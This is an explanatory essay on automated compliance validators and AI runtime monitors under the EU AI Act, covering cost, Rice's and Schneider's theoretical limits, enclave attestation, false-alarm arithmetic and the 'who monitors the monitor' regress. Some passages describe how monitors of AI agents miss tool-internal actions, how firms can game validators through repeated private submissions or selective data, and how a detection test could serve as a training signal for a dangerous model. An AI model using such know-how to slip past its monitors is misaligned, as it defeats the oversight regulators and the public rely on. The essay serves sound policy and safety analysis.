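# Automated compliance validators and AI monitors as enforcement tools: what they can check and who checks them

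## What automated validators are and why enforcement might be delegated to them

An automated compliance validator is a program that takes evidence about a company, a product or another program and returns a verdict on whether it obeys a stated rule. Some are a few lines of code, while others use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read files that a lawyer or auditor would otherwise have to read. Vendors already sell these tools to regulated companies, and some legal scholars and computer scientists now argue that regulators could rely on them too.

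The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats hiring as a high-risk use. A company that wants to sell applicant-ranking software in Europe therefore has to show that the product meets requirements such as keeping logs, allowing human oversight, being accurate enough for its purpose and using training data that are reasonably free of errors. Usually, a compliance officer or consultant judges this by reading the technical documentation and questioning the engineers. With an automated validator, the company instead submits the documentation to a program, which either passes the product or identifies the article of the Act that it breaks. A product that passes then goes on sale, perhaps without anyone having read the documentation.

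The Act calls this exercise conformity assessment, and it often involves no outsider. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider of a biometric system such as face recognition may choose between checking its own product and bringing in a notified body (an independent assessor that a government has approved), depending on whether it has applied the official technical standards. For the other uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, including hiring, the original text prescribes self-assessment, in which the provider checks its product and declares conformity "on its sole responsibility" (Annex VI, reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*). The Commission notes that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has since changed Article 43. Under the original text, the hiring company would have assessed itself anyway, and the new element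 is that a program carries out the assessment.

### Four steps from evidence to consequence

Enforcement has four steps: gathering evidence, testing it against a rule, returning a verdict and attaching a consequence. Tools called "automated" differ a good deal in which of these steps they run without a person, so the word means little unless those steps are specified.

| | Gather evidence | Test against the rule | Return a verdict | Attach a consequence |
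|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist tool | A person types in answers | Software | Software, often as a score or a list of gaps | A person |
| Runtime monitor | Software reads actions and logs as they occur | Software | Software | Software, if it can block the action; otherwise a person who receives the alert |
| AI inspector | Software, from files, data and models that the firm opens to it | A language model, fixed rules or a suite of tests | Software, with reasons | A person or a repair program |

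With a checklist tool, an employee answers questions about the product, and the program works out which duties apply and where the answers fall short. If the employee is wrong about the training data, the tool's assessment will be wrong too. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a test set for language models that judge compliance with the AI Act, mentions a chatbot of this type that helps firms assess themselves.

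A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs and can stop a forbidden action before it takes effect, which an annual audit cannot do. A monitoring agent is a runtime monitor that is itself an AI system. It watches another system or a whole firm continuously and can flag, block or report what it detects, whereas a validator may check a file only once.

The AI inspector in the table follows a plan by two Cambridge computer scientists, Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, which divides the work between two programs. The Inspector examines everything about an AI system that bears on the law and either finds nothing wrong or returns a diagnosis, such as a faulty dataset and the provision it breaks. The Mechanic then repairs the fault, for example by filtering the data, retraining the model or amending the documentation, and runs the Inspector again. This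 repeats until the Inspector finds no more faults. If that never happens, the surrounding program might pause the AI system. In this design, all four steps run without a person.

It is a blueprint that nobody has built in full. According to Marino and Lane, the checkers researchers have made so far either analyze text, such as documentation and logs, or run tests on models and datasets, and the two approaches have yet to be combined.

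The more steps are automated, the more harm an error in the test does. A false pass means the test reports compliance for something that breaks the rule. An employee who reads a false pass from a checklist tool may still notice that something is wrong, but in the Inspector and Mechanic loop, a false pass ends the repairs. A false alarm makes the Mechanic repair a compliant product, and Marino and Lane point out that an unnecessary repair can itself break compliance.

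### Who runs the validator

The same program can serve different interests depending on who operates it. A company that runs its own validator wants to find defects before a customer or a regulator does, and to spend less on consultants. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) mentions reports that Meta will automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. There is nothing improper about a company checking itself this way, but it has an interest in passing, it decides what the program can read, and it can reword the file and run the program again until the verdict improves.

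An outside auditor or certifier sells a verdict that customers and authorities have reason to believe. That verdict is slow and costly to produce. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), published in October 2025 by the British certification company BSI when it was not yet a notified body under the AI Act, lists an application fee of EUR 6,535 for a firm with up to ten sites. Reviewing documentation, datasets and models takes at least three more days at EUR 4,356 a day. The total is at least EUR 19,603, and BSI charges another EUR 2,390 a day to assess the firm's quality management. A cost study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners prepared for the European Commission (2022), before the Act was adopted, also found that qualified notified bodies were in extremely short supply. Software that did the reading would help with both the cost and the shortage. It would not solve a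 third problem, which is that the company under assessment chooses and pays the certifier.

A regulator's validator should serve the public. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, imagine a government AI system that answers a company's request for guidance almost immediately. Their shorter essay, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), suggests why regulators might want such help. Regulated firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data, and many agencies lack the resources to pursue them. But a validator does not by itself give a regulator access to more information than the firm submits or the law entitles the regulator to demand.

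### The argument from cost

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier are American lawyers who place themselves on opposite sides of the dispute over how strictly to regulate AI. They agree that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. They expect these systems to take over safety benchmarks, much of cybersecurity, and automated red-teaming, in which one AI model searches for ways to make another misbehave. The administrative tasks they list are keeping up with changes in the law, turning legal requirements into internal procedures, filing transparency reports, training staff, and corresponding with regulators.

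They are just as specific about where AI will not help. An AI agent that works on a computer cannot guard a data centre. Some red-teaming consists of people trying things out, so automating it would defeat the purpose. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), AI will not shorten the wait.

Most of the tasks O'Keefe and Frazier list are part of complying with rules, and only some involve judging whether the rules have been met. A validator does the judging, for example by running the safety benchmark and reporting whether the model stays within the legal limit. A program that drafts a transparency report only helps with compliance. Programs of that kind could bring large savings even if people still did as much of the enforcement as they do now.

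Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects costs to fall further than O'Keefe and Frazier do. He argues that compliance is mostly simple, repetitive legal work, which language models already do well. The AI Act's duties include documentation, record-keeping, summaries of datasets and instructions for users, and he claims that recent models can do at least part of every burdensome duty in the Act. He thinks the cost of compliance will come so near to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He makes exceptions for rules that need people by definition, such as those requiring a board to scrutinise a decision or a firm to consult the public, and for badly drafted rules, which he expects to be hard to automate.

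O'Keefe and Frazier answer that the costs have not fallen yet, so somebody still has to decide what to do in the meantime. They suggest letting some laws take effect only once software can handle compliance cheaply. They also expect more of the work to stay with humans than Ohm does, and they conclude by describing their claim that AI will lower compliance costs in some cases as "fairly modest". Ohm's view has some support from randomised experiments in which law students did typical legal tasks faster with AI tools. But neither he nor they have measured what an automated compliance department costs to run, so the modest claim is safer on the present evidence.

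Automated validators could reduce the burden of compliance assessments of AI systems, for which Marino and colleagues give three figures: up to two and a half days of work, EUR 7,500 per system, and up to 17% of the total expense of an AI project. All three are estimates from 2021, when the Act was a draft. Marino and colleagues credit the first figure to the European Commission and the second to Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, a short paper that mostly explains and criticises the Commission's numbers. The Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives a range of EUR 3,000 to 7,500 per application for verifying compliance, with the same amount at the top.

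The 17% comes from the CEPS study for the European Commission and is the estimated yearly cost of meeting the Act's requirements for one system (EUR 29,277) as a share of an assumed development cost of EUR 170,000, not the price of an assessment. CEPS objected when a lobby group multiplied that share by all European spending on AI. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) explains that the figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be about a tenth of the total, and only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. The study estimated that the cost in 2025 would be about 36% lower, or roughly 11% of the development cost, after allowing for good practice that firms follow anyway and for learning over time.

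Not all later estimates are lower. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the cost of following the Act's technical standards at about EUR 200,000 a year or more for smaller firms. This figure is per firm and the others are per system, so they do not contradict each other, but they do show how imprecise the estimates are.

How much of the EUR 29,277 automation could save depends on what the money is spent on. Documentation and record-keeping (EUR 4,390) and the provision of information (EUR 3,627) together make up about 27% of it. Robustness and accuracy (EUR 10,733) and human oversight (EUR 7,764) make up 63%. Software can run some of the accuracy tests, so the possible savings are not limited to the 27%. But if the law requires a competent person who can overrule the hiring program, the firm must still employ that person.

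The main objection to the cost argument is that cheaper paperwork need not mean safer products. Ohm's "compliance burden" covers the effort of interpreting, assessing and reporting, and he expressly excludes the changes in behaviour and design that a law requires. He could therefore be right about the cost of every form and report, and the hiring program could still rank people badly. The paperwork might even become a worse guide to the product, because a firm that once had to think about its training data to write about it can now generate that section in seconds. To build their test set, Marino and colleagues had a small language model write technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and legal experts gave these texts a median plausibility of 4 out of 5. Ohm himself worries that automated compliance could encourage increasingly complex rules, with room for arbitrage and fraud.

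The savings can still be useful. A small company that can afford six checks during development, instead of one before launch, may well fix more defects. That benefit comes from the extra checking, so it depends on how good the checks are.

### The argument from speed and scale

Marino and Lane think people would fail at assessing compliance even with unlimited money. A modern AI system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, trained on more data than any team could read. Its developers revise it constantly, and some systems continue to learn from live data after release, so the system has probably changed by the time human assessors finish their report. Marino and Lane conclude that software running alongside the system will have to handle compliance, and call this inevitable.

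Suppose the hiring program retrains every week on recruiters' choices. At EUR 7,500 per assessment, checking it after each update would cost EUR 390,000 a year, more than twice what the CEPS study assumes for building the system. A firm would probably assess only the first version and hope the result still held for later ones.

A sensible legal definition of which updates matter would reduce the number of assessments without any AI, since most updates arguably do not matter. In the Commission's public consultation before the Act, some respondents asked for repeated risk assessments when a product changes after its release, and some wanted a clearer definition of an important change. Such a definition would work less well for a system that drifts a little every week without making an important change on any particular day. For systems like that, Marino and Lane seem to be right that only automated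 tools can keep up.

However, a validator's speed is of no use if nobody knows what it should measure. Marino and Lane concede this, reporting that critics of the AI Act find no agreed benchmark for concepts as central as bias and interpretability, and that some doubt anyone can demonstrate that a language model meets a given specification. They write that if compliance really has grey areas, the value of the whole project is in jeopardy. The European Commission has met the problem in practice. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, it listed delays in appointing assessment bodies and a lack of technical standards, guidance and compliance tools, and warned that these could raise costs significantly. Like a human assessor, a validator needs a standard to test against, but it is less able to improvise one.

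The closed loop can also fail because the Mechanic makes repairs only until the Inspector stops objecting. This ensures compliance with the law only if the Inspector is very good at detecting violations. In discussing how to test their design, Marino and Lane note that an immature Inspector may endorse inadequate repairs. O'Keefe and Frazier raise a worse possibility: someone who wanted to build an AI system capable of engineering pathogens could use the output of the automated test meant to detect such systems as the training signal.

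### The argument from confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to show outsiders their training data, source code or model weights, which are often what an inspector most needs to see. An official who studies a trade secret will remember it and may later work for a competitor, whereas a program can be built to process the secret, report a result and keep nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier describe how a government AI system could store a firm's business information securely and give guidance on it, with no human official reading it unless it became relevant to a later dispute. In the hiring case, the regulator's program would examine the applicants' files and the ranking model, and the regulator's staff would learn only whether the product meets the data requirements.

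Marino and Lane suggest a different arrangement, in which the developer could own the Mechanic while an auditing company or a regulator owns the Inspector. This would provide an external check without opening certain sensitive parts of the system to outsiders. It would limit what the Inspector can access rather than what it can disclose. Marino and Lane accept that an Inspector with partial access may be unable to identify exactly what is wrong.

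O'Keefe and Frazier's version has a similar drawback, because a useful verdict reveals information about the product. A verdict of "Non-compliant" protects the secret, but the firm does not learn what to fix. If the verdict is "Your salary dataset contains too many errors", the firm can fix the fault, but everyone who reads the verdict learns that the product uses salary data. The firm can at least receive the detailed version in private. If the regulator's staff may see only the single word, they cannot check whether the program was right, and neither can a rejected applicant who believes it was wrong.

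They would have to trust the program and the evidence the firm supplied. A partial remedy is attestation, meaning cryptographic or hardware-backed proof that a stated program ran on stated data. A regulator could use it to confirm that the firm had not substituted a more lenient validator or a dataset other than the one it had registered. Marino and Lane list this sort of attestation, done without direct access to what is being attested, as an open problem. Even if engineers solve it, the proof will not show that the files the program checked describe the product the company sells.

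## What a validator can check in principle

Some legal duties leave a program almost nothing to judge, while others consist of little except judgement. Here are five real ones, starting with the easiest to automate:

1. The firm has filed a document. Under the AI Act, the hiring company must register itself and its product in an EU database before the product goes on sale. A program only has to look for the entry.
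2. A number is under a threshold. The Euro 6 standard allows a new diesel car to emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Once somebody has measured the exhaust, the test is a single comparison.
3. A forbidden action never occurs. The AI Act bars users of remote face recognition from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A program can search the execution trace, the recorded sequence of a system's actions, tool calls and outputs, for any action that lacks two earlier confirmations.
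4. The documentation is adequate. The AI Act requires technical documentation that gives the authorities, clearly and comprehensively, what they need to assess the product.
5. A risk is as low as is reasonable. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 obliges employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The AI Act has a close relative of this duty: providers must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, until what remains is acceptable.

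Policy-as-code is a rule written as a formal condition that a program can test without judgement. A programmer can write the duties to register, to stay under the exhaust limit and to wait for two confirmations in this form. The code usually tests slightly less than the law requires. A registry entry can be false, and two logged confirmations may come from people who clicked without looking at the photograph. Still, everyone can agree on what the code should return for a given record.

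Nobody can write such a condition for adequate documentation or reasonable risk, but some proposals don't separate these requirements from ones a program can check. *Closing the Verification Gap in the EU AI Act*, a post on a European Commission forum, proposes one architecture for all the articles it identifies as applying directly to a technical system, including Articles 9 to 15. Part of that architecture is a "rule engine" that turns legal requirements into automatic enforcement. A rule engine works well for Article 12, which covers keeping logs. But Article 9 includes a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and the post gives no results to suggest that an engine could handle it.

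### Open texture, rules and standards

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, explains much of the difficulty with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, which Hart called their open texture. Careful drafting can shrink the fringe but not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they would want in the ones they missed.

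The AI Act says that the documentation must describe the system's key design choices. Probably nobody has ever decided whether it was a key design choice for an engineer at the hiring company to fill in missing salaries with the average salary. A validator can return an answer, but that answer would be a new decision rather than an application of settled law.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as the exhaust limit, fixes what is allowed before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "reasonably practicable", leaves an official or a court to decide afterwards from the facts of the case. The British duty involves weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. The answer can change when a cheaper safeguard comes on the market, so a program that applied last year's answer could be wrong.

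One can replace a standard with a rule that roughly matches it, such as requiring the file to contain a section under each heading on an official list. A validator can check that rule exactly, but errors now come from the mismatch between the rule and the standard. The validator would pass nonsense under the right headings and reject an excellent file with an unusual layout.

The alternative is to use a language-model judge, which scores or classifies evidence against a rule. It will return a verdict on any standard. That verdict is in effect a prediction of what a competent lawyer would say, so the only way to measure the judge's accuracy is to compare its verdicts with those of lawyers, who disagree with one another about cases in the fringe. Marino and Lane acknowledge that computational compliance needs an objective ground truth to measure against, and they cite scholars who regard compliance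 as "hard to measure" and "not binary".

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), from the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute in Canada, describes a prototype with both kinds of check. It is a test environment for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as e-mail or a file system. A planning model first lists, in order, the tool calls it expects the user's request to need. A second model then carries out the task, and a monitor blocks any call that differs from the list in its tool, parameters or position. The monitor also checks disclosures separately against privacy law. For each one, it identifies the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared, and a language-model judge decides whether the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) or HIPAA (the American health privacy law) allows it. For example,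 a hospital agent may be acting lawfully if it sends lab results to an insurer for payment, but not if it sends the same results on the same terms to a marketing company.

The exact comparison made no errors with any of the three models that Duddu and colleagues used as agents. The judge wrongly blocked 4%, 7.5% and 10% of lawful disclosures, depending on the agent. It caught every unlawful disclosure by two of the agents but missed 18% of those by the third. These percentages are rough because they rest on at most 75 unlawful cases with simulated tools. The comparison's perfect score also means less than it seems to, because computers compare lists without error and a language model wrote the list. If the planner had included an unlawful step, the comparison would have approved it, and only the judge could have blocked it.

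### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more ambitious validator would read a product's code before release and establish that the product will never break the rule. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can do this for all programs. Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, states the result as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". A recursively enumerable set is one whose members some program can list, and a class of such sets corresponds to a property of what programs do. The property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For every such property, no procedure can read the code of an arbitrary program and always finish and correctly answer whether the program has the property.

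No checker can read any program and always report correctly whether it will ever send out a patient's record. Suppose one could. Take an arbitrary program P, and write a new program Q that runs P sealed off from the outside world and sends out a record if and only if P finishes. The checker's answer about Q would then also reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

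The theorem concerns only what a program does, so a validator can still check how the code is written, for instance whether it contains a call to the e-mail system. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A ranking model of fixed size that reads forms of fixed length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a checker could try them all. In practice, a form of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible versions, which is far too many to try.

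A more useful way around Rice's theorem is to have the checker pass a program only when it can prove compliance and reject everything else. The theorem allows this because the checker doesn't have to be right about every program. It never passes a non-compliant program, but it rejects some compliant ones. A regulator could accept these false alarms by making firms responsible for writing software simple enough to be proved compliant. This works for a small program that controls access to patient files, but for large language models, researchers do not have proofs of most of the properties a regulator would care about.

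### What a monitor can stop

A runtime monitor watches the product run and intervenes, so it doesn't need to predict anything. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers monitors that observe the steps of a run and terminate it when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

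The term has a technical meaning here, roughly "this never happens". Three conditions follow from how such a monitor works. The monitor must be able to evaluate each run without comparing it with other runs. Nothing later in a run may undo a violation, because the monitor has to decide based only on the run so far. Every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second state. The two-person rule for face recognition has the same form.

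Suppose the hiring program's ranking must not depend on an applicant's sex. When a monitor observes the program placing a woman 40th, it can't tell whether her sex made a difference, because that depends on where the program would have placed an otherwise identical man in a run that never took place. Schneider shows that all rules about information flow, meaning what one piece of data may reveal about another, depend on other runs in this way, so no monitor of this kind can enforce one exactly. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, for example by stopping the program if the program reads the applicant's sex, first name or photograph. But this also blocks harmless uses of those fields, and Schneider notes that the strictest such rule permits no runs at all.

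Duties to do something eventually also fall outside the result. If a firm must answer requests for personal data but has no deadline, no record can prove a violation, because the firm could still answer later. The GDPR sets a deadline of one month, which firms can extend in some cases, so a monitor can detect the breach when the time runs out. But halting the firm's software at that point will not produce the answer. Schneider says that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties, and later researchers made the point precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Others proved that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules beyond safety properties.

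Much of this matters less for enforcement after the fact. A regulator that wants to fine the firm for a late answer needs only a reliable record of the date.

Rice's and Schneider's results leave room for automated checking. A validator can inspect a finished run and determine whether a forbidden action occurred in it, however complicated the software. An auditor with access to the hiring program can run it twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the rankings. Schneider's result does not apply to this test because it uses two runs, but testing a sample of such pairs cannot prove that no other pair would get different rankings. Schneider also points out that monitors running in tandem enforce all their rules at once, so an engineer can build a complicated safety property out of simple ones.

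Engineers can also design a product to be checkable, as Duddu and colleagues did by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. The monitor can then compare the agent's calls with the plan without having to understand the agent. However, it also blocks harmless deviations. Duddu and colleagues consider this acceptable in a test environment, but it would be more of a nuisance in a product that people use every day.

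A monitor also has to be able to observe the relevant steps. In a set of 100 test cases, Duddu and colleagues found that their monitor alone prevented only 74% of forbidden operations on the computer. It stopped all of those that the agent requested openly, but only 48% of those that a tool issued from inside its own code, which the monitor could not observe. When they added restrictions in the operating system, the combination prevented every forbidden operation in the tests.

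### Getting the right evidence

Even a perfect test can give a false pass if it runs on the wrong evidence. Marino and Lane require the information their Inspector reads to be comprehensive, concurrent and attestable.

A comprehensive file covers every aspect of the product that bears on the law. This includes data governance, human oversight, accuracy, the intended use, which determines what rules apply, and whether the product is open source, which may exempt it from some of them. Suppose the hiring company's customers also use its program to choose whom to dismiss. If the file mentions only hiring, the Inspector will assess the product for the wrong purpose and may pass it. Marino and Lane consider such false passes a great risk. They also admit that assembling all the information for every law in every country where the product is sold is a lot of work.

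Information is concurrent if it describes the product as it is now, including passing events such as anomalies and cyberattacks. Marino and Lane say that a delay of even a fraction of a second raises the risk of error. This is true for a monitor that has to block an action. For documentation, it matters more that the file describes the version of the model on sale, which a file from last month may still do.

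Information is attestable if the validator can verify it without trusting its source. The hiring company has an interest in the verdict, and it may have bought its training data from a broker or downloaded it from a public site. The most developed technique for verifying such information relies on special hardware.

### How attestation works

Some modern processors can set aside an enclave, a sealed region of memory that even the owner of the machine cannot read or alter. The processor also holds a secret signing key from its manufacturer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these two features to let an auditor test a model without seeing it, while the developer never sees the test. Marino is one of the authors. The method relies on hashes, short fingerprints of files that change if anyone alters a single character. It goes as follows:

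1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of test questions.
2. The machine starts an enclave from a published software image. The processor computes the hash of that image and signs a statement containing the hash and a fresh encryption key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the hash against the published image. If both match, the developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
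4. The enclave computes the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, runs the test and outputs one overall result.
5. The processor signs a statement that ties the hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave confirms that its hash matches the log before it answers.

Schnabl and colleagues built this on Amazon's cloud with a small version of Meta's Llama model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for language models. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7, but according to the paper's own prices, that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. Memory limits also forced the team to compress the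 model, which then scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice exam, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Their design can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the published score would still be the compressed model's lower score.

Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU, and newer GPUs have their own enclaves. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Nvidia H100 with an Intel processor. Attesting the same multiple-choice exam added between 0.9% and 12.6% to the running time, depending on the model and on whether the questions fitted into protected memory. The baseline was a run already inside an enclave, so these figures exclude the enclave's own overhead, which is below 7% in benchmarks that Duddu and colleagues cite. In KNOX, recording and attesting every action of the agent added less than 1% relative to the same baseline.

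Checks on large datasets can still be slow. If the data stay on an ordinary disk, the machine's owner could swap records during the test, so Chantasantitam and colleagues compute a hash of each record as the enclave reads it. For a simple statistic over a large collection of books, hashing lengthened the run by 74%, from about 5.5 hours to 9.6. Many of the AI Act's data requirements would call for similarly simple calculations over many records.

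Availability is another limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, Google and Amazon both rent out machines with enclaves, but neither offers attested answers through Vertex AI or Bedrock, the services many firms use to get their language models. A hiring company that builds on one of those services could not attest the model's answers.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) says that attestation proves which code and configuration ran, "not that they behaved correctly". A signed verdict from a poor language-model judge is therefore still unreliable. In KNOX, the signature identifies the judge, but regulators would have to measure the judge's accuracy themselves.

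The signature also cannot show that the data are complete. If the hiring company has one clean dataset and one full of errors, it can submit the clean one and receive a valid proof that the test ran on it. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system partly fixes this because it can also attest training. A chain of signatures could then prove that a particular dataset produced the model, so the company could no longer show the regulator a dataset it had never used. No such chain exists for a log of customer complaints. If an employee deletes embarrassing complaints before the enclave reads the log, the hash will still match the shortened log.

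These checks also depend on the hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the enclave, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. Chantasantitam and colleagues and Duddu and colleagues all exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, though Duddu and colleagues mention recent attacks of this kind that extract secrets by tapping the memory. A company testing its own product on its own premises has that access. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers. This makes a forged result harder to pass off, but the secrets would leak if any one enclave failed.

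### How many flags are right

Now suppose the evidence is sound and the validator flags 99% of the systems that break a rule and 1% of those that obey it. Both error rates are then 1%, which some proposals would make the legal maximum. If a regulator runs the validator on 10,000 systems, of which 2% break the rule, it flags 198 of the 200 violators and 98 of the 9,800 compliant systems. Of these 296 flags, 67% are correct.

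If only 0.2% of the systems break the rule, there are 20 violators and about 100 false alarms, so only 17% of the flags are correct, even though the validator's error rates haven't changed. In general, if p is the share of systems that break the rule, m the rate of false passes among violators and a the rate of false alarms among compliant systems, the share of correct flags is p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]. When p is small, the false alarms come from a much larger group and outnumber the real violations.

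The last two rows of this table use the KNOX judge's error rates when it monitored two of the agents, Llama and Gemma. Nobody has shown that these rates would hold for a regulator's caseload, so the rows only illustrate the effect.

| Systems that break the rule | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate | Violators flagged | Compliant systems flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 198 | 98 | 67% |
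| 0.2% | 1% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 2% | 0% | 4% | 200 | 392 | 34% |
| 2% | 18.2% | 7.5% | 164 | 735 | 18% |

The judge in the third row catches every violation, but two out of three of its flags are still wrong. To make flags more trustworthy, an engineer has to reduce false alarms. Cutting them from 1% to 0.1% in the first row would raise the share of correct flags from 67% to 95%, while the same improvement in false passes would leave it at 67%.

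Whether this is a problem depends on what happens after a flag. The validator works well if an inspector then checks each of the 296 flagged systems, because she finds 198 violators and avoids 9,704 other inspections. If each flag triggers an automatic fine, 98 innocent firms are fined. A pass is highly reliable in this example, since only 2 of the 9,704 systems that pass break the rule. That is mostly because violations are rare, and a regulator who passed every system without checking would still be right 98% of the time.

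The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated checks. If the hiring company retrains every week and the validator's errors are independent from week to week, a product that always complies has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### When firms can prepare for the test

A firm that breaks the rule can use the same arithmetic to its advantage if it can run the validator in private. Each version it submits has a 1% chance of a false pass. If it tries 50 versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The chance is higher if the firm learns from each rejection.

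Error rates that researchers measured on firms that had never seen the test may not hold once the test is public. How much this matters depends on the duty. Publishing the check for a registry entry does no harm, because the easiest way to pass is to register. A threshold is more vulnerable if the firm can tell when it is being measured. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and clean their exhaust only then. For a standard such as adequate documentation, the validator tests for signs of quality, which a firm can generate with a language model for almost nothing.

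A regulator can publish the rule and keep the test cases secret. Schnabl and colleagues propose a design that hides the questions from the developer to prevent "cheating" and publishes only their hash, so that the auditor cannot replace them unnoticed. But a firm that fails a secret test cannot check the questions for mistakes, and each overall score reveals a little about the questions, so the regulator would also have to limit the number of attempts.

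If half of the 200 violators in the example learn to pass, the validator flags 99 of the remaining 100 and still raises 98 false alarms. Only half of its flags are now correct, and its false-pass rate has risen from 1% to just over 50%, even though its code hasn't changed.

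## Who monitors the monitor: the theory

A regulator who relies on a validator needs a reason to trust its verdicts, because firms may have learned to fool it, or the company that operates it may earn more from passes than from failures. Somebody could check the validator, but the checker can make mistakes or take money too, so somebody would have to check the checker. This is the monitoring regress, in which every monitor that people trust to enforce a rule seems to need another.

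The problem is much older than computers. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, contrasts Juvenal with a character in Plato's *Republic* who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The regress can be set out as an argument:

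1. A firm that gains from breaking a rule obeys it only if a reliable monitor checks the firm.
2. A monitor is reliable only if another reliable monitor checks it.
3. The checks never run in a circle, so each monitor needs a new one above it.
4. Nobody can supply an endless chain of monitors.
5. Therefore, no firm obeys a rule that it gains from breaking.

Hurwicz observes that people enforce many rules fairly well, if not perfectly. The conclusion is therefore false, and because it follows from the premises, at least one premise must be wrong. Each proposal for ending the regress amounts to a claim about which one.

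### Why a monitor might need monitoring

The French economist Jean Tirole gave the best-known argument for premise 2. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper that preceded his 1986 article on the subject, describes an organisation with three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, so she hires an engineer as the supervisor to examine a sample and report how many are faulty.

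If the owner can see every payment between the other two, she can pay the engineer a fixed salary. He then has no reason to lie, so she learns everything from his report and cuts the worker's pay when it is bad. Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Each faulty part in the report costs the worker money, so he will pay the engineer to leave it out, and the two can share what they save. In this example, the owner then learns nothing from the engineer, however much she pays, so she gains nothing by hiring him.

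Tirole stresses that the example is extreme. If the quality of the parts eventually shows, the owner can make the engineer's pay depend on it, which gives the engineer a reason to report accurately. Tirole also expects most hidden rewards to be something other than cash. For the certifier of the hiring program, the reward could be next year's contract from the hiring company. A regulator can remove that reward by choosing the certifier instead of letting the company choose. Researchers have tried this arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

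A supervisor can also take a bribe not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this deal, made before any inspection, from a deal to misreport what an inspection found. The deal not to inspect is probably the greater danger with software, because the operator of a validator doesn't have to falsify a verdict if its contract with the hiring company leaves the salary data out of the files the program reads.

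### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz suggests using three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This contradicts premise 3, because the checks run in a circle and no fourth guard is needed. Three certifiers could do the same if each re-examined another's files.

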